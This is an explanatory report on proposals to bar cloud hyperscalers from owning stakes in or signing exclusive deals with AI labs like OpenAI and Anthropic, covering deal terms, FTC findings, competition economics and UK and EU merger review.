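# Barring cloud hyperscalers from equity stakes and exclusive deals with AI labs

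## The proposal and the deals it targets

The proposal would bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from owning stakes in AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from signing exclusive contracts with them. The full version would also apply to existing deals, so Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google their stakes in Anthropic. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington, explicitly asks governments to break up the exclusive deals. It also calls for separating businesses at different levels of the AI industry, but this would rule out the stakes only on a strict reading.

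Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the three largest companies that rent out computing over the internet. They are known as hyperscalers, or cloud giants. An AI lab is a company that develops large AI models, and the two that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The cloud giants supply these labs and have other important ties to them. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*).

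### Why AI labs need the cloud giants

The industry has four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) cites estimates that each company has 80 to 95% of its market. Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market in 2024, according to the same paper, while Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave competed for the rest. Labs rent this capacity, known as compute, to train their models and then run them for customers. Other companies build applications on top of the models, from coding assistants to customer-service bots.

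One company can work in several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and office software. Amazon has its own chips (Trainium) and models (Nova), and Microsoft also trains models. The Open Markets Institute's May 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes both companies' models as not widely used.

Labs have needed the cloud giants for money, compute and customers. Von Thun and Hanley put money first, arguing that training a large model costs so much that an independent start-up can hardly survive without a sponsor. In 2024 Microsoft held about $75 billion in cash, Google $100 billion and Amazon $89 billion. By then Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had put a combined $6 billion into Anthropic.

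Anthropic, at least, can now raise capital from sources other than the cloud companies, which weakens this part of the argument. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Amazon and Google had contributed about $41 billion between them before the listing, well under half of what Anthropic had raised. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its initial public offering (IPO) had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

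Compute is harder to replace, because few companies can supply it at the scale a leading lab needs. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent 251% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had fallen to 48%, Rijo reports, but only because revenue had grown even faster than spending.

Most recently, AI labs have come to depend on the cloud companies for customers. A large business usually already has a cloud account with an approved supplier and a negotiated contract, so adding Claude to that account is easier than signing up a new vendor. Lichtenberg, using figures from the prospectus, reports that the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026.

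### Who asks for what

Von Thun and Hanley wrote *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* for the Open Markets Institute, which published it with Mozilla in October 2024. On the report's web page, the institute asks governments to halt mergers, break up existing exclusive agreements, and apply "structural separation and vertical integration restrictions" across the industry. Structural separation bars one company from owning businesses at two given levels of a supply chain. The institute also wants non-discrimination rules, which would require cloud giants to sell compute to rivals on fair terms, and rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers.

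This list of demands contains no outright ban on minority shareholdings. A strict reading of "structural separation" would ban them, since even a 14% non-voting stake would count as owning a business at another level. A looser reading would only bar a cloud giant from controlling a lab. Von Thun and Hanley call for structural separation "where necessary", which allows either reading.

The institute repeated its demands in July 2025 in *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, when it joined more than 90 public interest organisations in a common call on AI policy. The coalition's shared priority of AI systems that are open, competitive and free from corporate gatekeeping is much vaguer, so joining the call does not imply support for forced share sales.

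The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, goes further. Its undated *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms that separation could take. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Another would make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses. A third would stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would cover Nvidia, a company that tends to be left out of the Open Markets debate about cloud partnerships. A contributor to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* likewise wants Congress to separate AI models from data centres and hardware, much as the Depression-era Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

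People often run four different demands together under the heading of "breaking up" these partnerships, and each would do something different to the companies as they stood in November 2026:

- **No new stakes.** A cloud giant could keep the shares it has but buy no more. Such a rule would have stopped Google from buying about $10 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the IPO, and would have left its earlier holding alone.
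- **Sale of existing stakes.** Amazon and Google would have to find buyers for Anthropic shares worth about $308 billion at the IPO price, and Microsoft for its large holding in OpenAI.
- **No exclusivity.** A lab could rent from any cloud and sell through any cloud. Ownership would not change.
- **No in-house models at cloud companies.** Google would have to give up either Gemini or its cloud, and Amazon would face the same choice over Nova.

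A government could adopt any one of these measures without the others. If Amazon sold its one-seventh stake in Anthropic, it would still rent chips to Anthropic and sell Nova, which competes with Claude. Closing Nova would leave the stake in place. The right combination depends on what harm the rule is meant to prevent.

The Open Markets Institute's work in 2026 has mostly addressed a separate issue, the danger of a financial crash. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer argues that AI companies are running up debts their revenues cannot plausibly cover, and that governments should refuse to rescue them. *Brace for Impact*, an October report the institute produced with Americans for Financial Reform, examines how an AI crash could spread through the financial system. Scherer, who co-wrote the report, then asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to stop Anthropic's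 listing. His article, *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026), cited nearly $900 billion of spending commitments in the footnotes to the company's accounts. The listing went ahead less than three weeks later.

The institute has also rejected one alternative to private ownership, calling government equity stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* of 17 November 2026. The 2024 roadmap is still the source for its demands on the partnerships themselves, though the deals it describes have since changed substantially.

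### What a deal consists of

A typical deal has up to four parts. The hyperscaler takes an equity stake in the lab, with or without voting rights. The lab promises to buy compute. An exclusivity term may bind the lab to a single cloud or reserve its models for a single partner. The hyperscaler resells the lab's models to its own customers for a fee.

Money therefore runs in both directions. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the IPO, while Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of services from Amazon over ten years. The purchases are much the larger side of the ledger. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor blog's tally of signed compute contracts, attributes $730.4 billion of them to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*,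 gives the minimum that Anthropic owes each cloud giant. The main commitments to the three companies, as of November 2026, are these:

| Lab | Cloud giant | Purchases | Period or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2026 prospectus |
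| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | agreed October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | agreed November 2025 and February 2026 |

The commitments in the table are not equally firm. Anthropic owes its minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean points out that it pays only as the supplier delivers. Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier fails to fix a material breach, and AIStockWire adds that it can drop parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft does not deliver. OpenAI has no public prospectus, and the companies have not disclosed cancellation terms for most of its commitments, so its $250 billion could be less firm than Anthropic's $110 billion.

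### OpenAI: from one cloud to several

Of these partnerships, only Microsoft's with OpenAI was ever fully exclusive. It began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's sole cloud provider. In September 2020 Microsoft also took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. The two companies extended the arrangement in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, agreeing that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's research, its products and the interface (API) through which developers pay to use its models. As a result, a business that wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud provider had to go to Microsoft.

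OpenAI soon wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft was willing to build for it. In January 2025, on the day OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity and accepted a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI rent elsewhere only after Microsoft had the chance to supply the capacity itself. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure.

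OpenAI's recapitalisation of 28 October 2025 turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's right to a capped share of profits became an ordinary equity stake of roughly 27%, which the companies valued at about $135 billion. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Azure would remain the only cloud for the API until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

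The API right lasted only six more months. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, although new products still normally go to Azure first. In June, City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* described both GPT models and Claude as on sale through the platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

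Microsoft's current stake in OpenAI is less certain than its contract terms. The 27% figure dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since sold many new shares, which reduces the percentage held by any existing shareholder who does not buy more. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If Microsoft bought no shares in that round and nothing else changed, its stake would fall from 27% to between 23% and 24%.

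Amazon, the largest investor in the round, agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion paid at once and the other $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. The full sum would buy about 6% of OpenAI at the $840 billion post-round valuation listed by the Open Markets Institute. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion contract signed with Amazon the previous November, and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. This exclusivity was much narrower than Microsoft's had been.

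Microsoft and Amazon now each have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has been an investor in Anthropic since November 2025. In 2024, a critic could still fairly say that each lab had its own backer. A ban on exclusive contracts would now change little at OpenAI, but a ban on stakes would undo more investments than it would have when the institute first published its demands.

### Anthropic: many partners, large stakes

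Anthropic never had an exclusive cloud provider. Google supplied it with computing both before and after Amazon invested. Amazon's agreements of September 2023 and November 2024, worth $4 billion each, made Amazon the "primary" provider and gave Amazon's customers early access to some features for adapting Claude to their own data. These terms favored Amazon but left Anthropic free to train and sell elsewhere. Microsoft became a third supplier and reseller in November 2025.

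When trading began on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's report of the final prospectus. At $83 a share, their holdings were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. These percentages count only shares already issued. Amazon's holding is closer to 11% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Lichtenberg uses, presumably because that valuation also counts shares yet to be issued for notes and employee awards. If the prospectus figures exclude the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought, which Anthropic confirmed on 20 November, each stake would be 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points smaller.

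None of this stock carries a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which belong mainly to "strategic business partners" and have the same economic rights as ordinary shares. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company of their own, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A forced sale by Amazon and Google would therefore create new votes, though the founders would keep their 50.1%.

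Amazon's stake could rise well above 14.6% because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Amazon had already converted some of its notes into preferred stock. It can convert the rest only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the IPO. Since 14.6% is above that limit, the remaining notes appear to stay as debt for now. But Amazon could still waive the limit, and full conversion would bring its stake to 23.6%. Anyone drafting a ban on new stakes will have to decide whether converting an existing note counts as one.

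Amazon and Google may invest more in Anthropic under contracts that predate its listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's July 2026 accounts, lists a facility under which Amazon could still invest $15 billion. The facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", which would be about May 2029 if the IPO counts as one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts.

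These conditions tie the investment to the compute purchases, which complicates banning one without the other. If a government banned further investment but left the supply contracts in place, Anthropic would lose the remaining funding and still owe an average of about $17 billion a year to Google and $11 billion to Amazon. It could probably afford this at its present size, with revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but a younger lab with a similar contract might not.

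Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a fee on each sale of Claude through their cloud marketplaces. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. The 44% of revenue that comes through these channels therefore includes money that Anthropic does not keep. The fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the arrangement also lets the three companies see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms.

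A rule against exclusivity would change almost nothing at Anthropic, which already rents from and sells through all three cloud giants. Minimum purchase commitments totaling $276.2 billion tie it to them. These commitments don't bar Anthropic from buying from other suppliers, but a minimum can have the same effect as exclusivity if it is large enough to use up most of what the lab would otherwise spend elsewhere.

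## How the deals could weaken competition

Critics fear the partnerships could harm competition in three ways. A large cloud provider that owns part of a lab may compete less hard against it. The provider may withhold compute from other labs, or prevent other clouds from winning its partner lab's business. It may also use what it learns as an investor and supplier to copy the lab's work. The best evidence on all three comes from a US government study of the deals as they stood in 2024.

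### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which doesn't require it to accuse companies of breaking the law. Fortune (2024) put the investments under study at more than $19 billion. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and agency staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

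Staff read contracts, board notes and strategy papers that outsiders had never seen. They could not judge the effect on competition because they did not collect evidence from rival labs, smaller clouds or customers. They also removed most names, so a typical finding is that "at least one" cloud company did something, and readers cannot tell which.

All three cloud companies had a claim on their labs' profits and a share of some of the labs' revenue. Microsoft's profit share was capped at $92 billion, according to press reports. Rights to influence the labs varied more. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one director had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years.

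OpenAI's exclusive use of Microsoft's cloud was already public. Staff also found a less visible restriction in at least one partnership. The lab could not release a model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. A lab bound by that clause has little to offer customers who are choosing between its API and the partner's cloud.

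Much of the investment came back to the investors as cloud revenue. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which by then had invested $8 billion, and $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud company had claimed publicly that it negotiated them separately. One of these companies listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal.

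Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the investor's cloud, and serving the lab costs the investor 70 cents per dollar of sales. The investor gets its shares for a net $2.8 billion, while a venture fund would pay the full $4 billion. The saving disappears if the lab would have rented from that cloud anyway. The investor also takes less risk because it can resell the computing capacity if the lab fails, as one company noted internally. The AI Now Institute argues that cloud companies are best placed to win the AI race because selling compute is the quickest way to profit from AI. For the lab, the arrangement may just mean cheaper capital. But it harms competition if a cloud company with better prices loses the contract because it can't also afford to invest in the lab.

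Based on these terms, staff were concerned that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and skilled people, make it costly for a lab to change clouds, and give the hyperscalers sensitive information that others can't get.

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report but dissented from the section containing this cautious list of concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the section speculation that a quick study of three deals could not support. He wrote that readers should skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also thought AI might be the most significant challenge so far to the big technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to stop them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI innovators. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting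 Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections but valued the new detail on how the deals work. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between clouds and labs restrict free speech.

Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman, and the agency does not appear to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships. He inherited a broad investigation of Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 the agency had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors (Bloomberg, *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*, 2026). That investigation covers cloud software and AI products, so it could still extend to the OpenAI deal. Ferguson also told Bloomberg that the FTC was beginning to examine "acqui-hires", in which a large company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up (*US Is Scrutinizing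 Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). The agency's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed in September, concerns dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026).

### Softer rivalry between investor and lab

Suppose Amazon raises the price of its Nova models, or spends less on improving them, and loses a customer. Without a stake in Anthropic, Amazon would lose everything it earned from that customer, but as a shareholder it gets a little back if the customer moves to Anthropic's Claude.

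A cloud company that owns part of an AI lab recovers some profit when its customers switch to that lab. For each customer it loses, it recovers on average its share of the lab multiplied by the fraction of lost customers who go there and by the lab's profit on each of them. If half the lost customers go to the lab and it makes $100 on each, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic returns $6.70 per lost customer. Amazon's stake would return $11.80 if it converted all its notes and reached 23.6%.

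| Stake | Recovered per lost customer, *d* = 0.2 | Recovered per lost customer, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic, 13.4% (November 2026) | $2.68 | $6.70 |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 14.6% (November 2026) | $2.92 | $7.30 |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 23.6% (after full conversion) | $4.72 | $11.80 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 27% (October 2025) | $5.40 | $13.50 |
| Full merger, 100% | $20.00 | $50.00 |

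Non-voting shares create the same incentive, because the return depends only on a claim to the lab's profit. Amazon's managers can act on that incentive when they set Nova's price and budget, without communicating with anyone at Anthropic.

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) distinguishes two things that shares can give an investor, a claim on profits and control over decisions. A stake without control weakens the investor's reason to compete but not the other company's. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the whole gain from any customer it takes from Amazon. Control combined with a small claim on profits can be worse for competition than a full merger, because the investor could make the lab raise its prices, bear only a small part of the lab's loss, and keep all the profit from customers who switch to the investor's own product.

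Defenders of the deals argue that the sums are small. If Google also earns $100 from each customer, it still loses $93.30 when one leaves, so it has a strong reason to compete. Customers who leave Gemini can choose ChatGPT and many other models as well as Claude, so *d* may be well below one half.

But stakes in several labs add up, and Amazon now has one in OpenAI too. The supply contracts also return money. Suppose each new customer makes the lab buy another $60 of compute from its investor, which earns 30% on the sale. That is $18 per customer gained by the lab, or $9 per customer the investor loses when *d* is 0.5. Google's stake returns less than that, and a ban on stakes would not remove it. (The effect vanishes while the lab is still using up a minimum it must pay for anyway.)

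Company documents give mixed evidence on whether the deals discourage cloud companies from developing their own models. FTC staff found that executives at one cloud company agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense given their investment in a lab. At least one company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

### Shutting out other labs and other clouds

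Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of an input or sales channel they need, or worsening their access to it. A cloud giant could refuse to sell compute to its lab's competitors, charge them more or make them wait, but it would lose sales by doing so. Suppose Google would have earned $30 from the compute a rival lab needs to serve one customer. If Google refuses to sell it and the rival loses the customer, Google gives up $30 and, with the same numbers as before, gets back $6.70 through Anthropic. If the rival finds compute elsewhere, Google gets nothing back.

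Refusing to sell compute to a rival lab costs Google nothing when compute is so scarce that another buyer will take the capacity at the same price. Google also gains more from refusing if the rival's customer moves to Gemini instead of Anthropic, because it keeps the full $100, over seven times what it would get through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic. Google's motive to deny other labs compute therefore comes much more from Gemini than from its Anthropic shares, and selling the shares would leave most of that motive in place.

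Compute was scarce when the FTC was gathering evidence. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. One company also complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of the chips. Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that they were short of AI capacity. This evidence doesn't prove that any cloud company turned a start-up away to protect a partner, since customers have to wait during a shortage even when every supplier behaves fairly.

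Skilled people are also scarce. FTC staff pointed to 2024 deals that took the chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection to Microsoft, Character.AI's to Google and Adept's to Amazon. A start-up that loses its leaders and best researchers may no longer be much of a rival. But a company can hire people without a stake or an exclusive contract, so the proposed ban would not stop such hiring.

Exclusive deals can also hurt other cloud providers. While OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, no competitor could win one of the world's largest computing customers. Even without an exclusivity clause, switching clouds is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and, judging by its public code, was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips make switching harder, because labs can rent them only through those companies' clouds and must rewrite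 software to use other chips.

The main reply is that labs have been able to buy compute from other providers. The law professor Barnett (2026) points out in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and a deal with Google's cloud that June. The Google deal is especially hard to reconcile with the foreclosure theory, because Google agreed to supply compute to a lab that competes with both Gemini and Anthropic. But OpenAI is a huge customer with several suppliers to choose from, so its success is weak evidence of how a cloud giant would treat a small lab.

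### Using a lab's confidential information

An investor that also supplies a lab's compute can learn a lot about the lab's technology and business. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, and some also gave it the right to test that technology or sell products based on it. At least one cloud company saw its lab's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its lab's outputs. Staff also found that at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

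One fear is that a lab's investor will learn the results of research the lab paid for and build a cheaper version. The lab would then earn less from its discovery and have less reason to pay for the next one. One company's own documents mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

The labs defend these deals by saying that they agreed to share information and got benefits in return, including discounted compute, technical support and chips designed around their needs. The FTC study found that cloud companies had access to valuable information and that some planned to use it, but it did not establish that anyone broke a contract. The fear that cloud companies will use this information against the labs is also in tension with the fear that the deals will make them compete less with the labs. If Amazon used Anthropic's methods to improve Nova, it would be competing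 harder against Claude, at least for a while.

A case outside the cloud business suggests that companies take the risk seriously. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, then cut ties with it, as did many others, according to a 2026 letter from Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal to the US competition authorities. Presumably these customers did not want a supplier part-owned by a competitor to see their plans. An AI lab that depends on a large cloud company for compute and customers would find it much harder to cut ties.

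Selling the stakes would solve only part of the problem. All three major cloud providers offer their own models in the marketplaces where they resell other companies' models, and at least one uses its marketplace data to compare how much customers use each model. It can do so even when it owns no stake in the lab that made the model.

### The case that the deals help competition

Barnett thinks the critics have misread the partnerships, which he sees as an efficient division of labour in which labs supply research talent and cloud companies supply money and computing power. Like von Thun and Hanley, he thinks a young lab can hardly do without a sponsor, because venture funds may refuse so large a risk and a company without revenue would struggle to list on a stock market. He argues that OpenAI might still be a relatively unknown start-up without Microsoft, whose money helped it overtake Google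 in chatbots and begin to threaten Google's search business.

Barnett therefore asks critics how else an independent lab could have raised the money and reached the market as quickly. Comparing the real deals with an ideal market in which labs need no sponsor would be what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy". If governments block the partnerships, Barnett expects cloud companies to develop more models themselves and fewer independent labs to enter. He also notes that Microsoft backed other model developers, such as Mistral and Inflection, and reads this as spreading bets in an uncertain market. That may be so, but an investor with stakes in several competing labs also recovers more in total when it loses customers to them.

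The financing argument is persuasive for OpenAI's early years. It is much weaker for Anthropic since it went public, though a new lab could still need a rich backer.

Barnett is less convincing on exclusivity. He treats OpenAI as free to license its technology to Microsoft's competitors and cites its agreement to put ChatGPT into Apple's products. But OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Microsoft's cloud until April 2026, after his article appeared, and that was the restriction that mattered most to Amazon and Google as cloud sellers. He is also reassured that the investors don't control the labs. Their lack of control makes the worst scenarios less likely, such as an investor ordering a lab to raise prices, but an investor can compete less aggressively without controlling the lab.

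### Did the partners hold back?

In a 2024 roadmap from the Open Markets Institute, Von Thun and Hanley predicted that Microsoft would be reluctant to build its own frontier models (the most advanced kind) in competition with OpenAI. They also thought OpenAI had little reason to compete aggressively with Microsoft, and that Anthropic's ties to Google and Amazon raised similar concerns on a smaller scale. As an early example, they cited Microsoft's retirement of its voice assistant Cortana after it launched Copilot, which used OpenAI's models.

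The prediction looks wrong for Google. It launched Gemini in December 2023, less than two months after agreeing to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic, and Gemini is now among the strongest models on the market. The evidence on Amazon is less clear. It announced Nova on 3 December 2024, eleven days after announcing another $4 billion for Anthropic, so the investment did not stop it from competing, but Nova has not become widely used. Amazon may have put less effort into Nova because it already had Claude to sell, or Nova may have been worse than rival models.

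Microsoft fits the prediction best. It long relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models while developing smaller ones called Phi. Its AI division did not release a large model it had trained from start to finish until August 2025, when it released MAI-1-preview. Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft could now pursue artificial general intelligence independently, which implies that their contract had restricted it from doing so. If so, the contract did more to hold Microsoft back than its financial interest as an OpenAI shareholder.

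The labs did compete with their cloud partners. In June 2025 OpenAI was offering business customers discounts on ChatGPT that undercut Microsoft's AI products, according to press reports that Barnett cites. Both labs now rent from several clouds and sell through all three hyperscalers. The 2024 prediction that partners would avoid competing has mostly failed, though Microsoft before late 2025 is an important exception.

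Product launches can't show whether the deals weakened competition, because nobody can observe the same market without the deals. Gemini might have been cheaper if Google had owned no part of Anthropic. An incentive worth a few dollars in every hundred would not show up in a list of new models. Companies without such stakes don't provide a clean comparison either. Meta and Apple both avoided investing in model developers, but Meta built its own large models while Apple turned to ChatGPT.

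Critics of the deals may also have changed the outcome they predicted. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while competition authorities were examining the partnership. The same pressure could have helped loosen the contracts, though OpenAI's need for more compute would be enough to explain the change. If internal budgets showed that Amazon or Google cut spending on its own models after investing in Anthropic, and executives gave the stake as the reason, that would be far stronger evidence of harm than anything in the public record.

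## Why British and EU merger reviews let the deals stand

Britain's competition regulator examined five deals between large technology companies and AI labs from December 2023 to March 2025. The European Commission looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI during the same period. Neither regulator stopped a deal. In most cases they did not assess whether the deal would harm competition, because a merger authority can judge only deals that legally count as mergers, and most of these did not.

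### What counts as a merger

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must first show that two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", which usually means that one has gained some control over the other. The law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy in practice without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means holding a majority. The CMA can review a deal that gives a buyer any of these levels for the first time or raises the buyer to a higher one. If the level stays the same, the CMA has no power to review the deal, however much the buyer invests.

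In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explained that a contract to supply compute can give the supplier influence over a lab, even without votes or board seats, if it makes the lab so dependent that the supplier can sway its commercial decisions.

The deal must also be big enough. In 2024, this meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million (raised to £100 million in January 2025), or that the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA has four months to act from the deal's completion or from the date the main facts became known, whichever is later.

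The EU's test is harder to meet. Its Merger Regulation applies only when a company gains lasting control of another, meaning the possibility of exercising decisive influence over it. EU law has no equivalent of Britain's material influence test, so a minority stake that gives an investor strong but not decisive influence falls outside the regulation, whatever it cost. Deals that do involve control must also meet turnover thresholds, mainly €5 billion worldwide for the companies combined and €250 million within the EU for each of at least two of them.

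### Microsoft and OpenAI in Britain

By the time the CMA looked closely at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it had lost its best chance to review it. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI's policy since its first investment in 2019. The CMA had not investigated that investment because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new $10 billion agreement. The CMA again took no action, because Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new agreement had not changed that. The four-month limit for reviewing the 2019 investment had long expired, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control.

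Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have made that move. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Altman returned to OpenAI within the week, with a largely new board. The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December.

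The UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), found that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement as OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign, and Microsoft had only an indirect say over the new board.

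Microsoft had modest formal rights for so large an investor. It had no seat on OpenAI's board, and its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. But internal documents showed that Microsoft had more influence than its contracts suggested. The CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over the company's commercial policy. That influence was weakening by late 2024, because OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a round with several other investors and obtained a credit line from a group of banks.

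Compute gave Microsoft more influence over OpenAI. As the exclusive supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI, and the CMA found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property also gave it influence. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have been content with, and in August 2023 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

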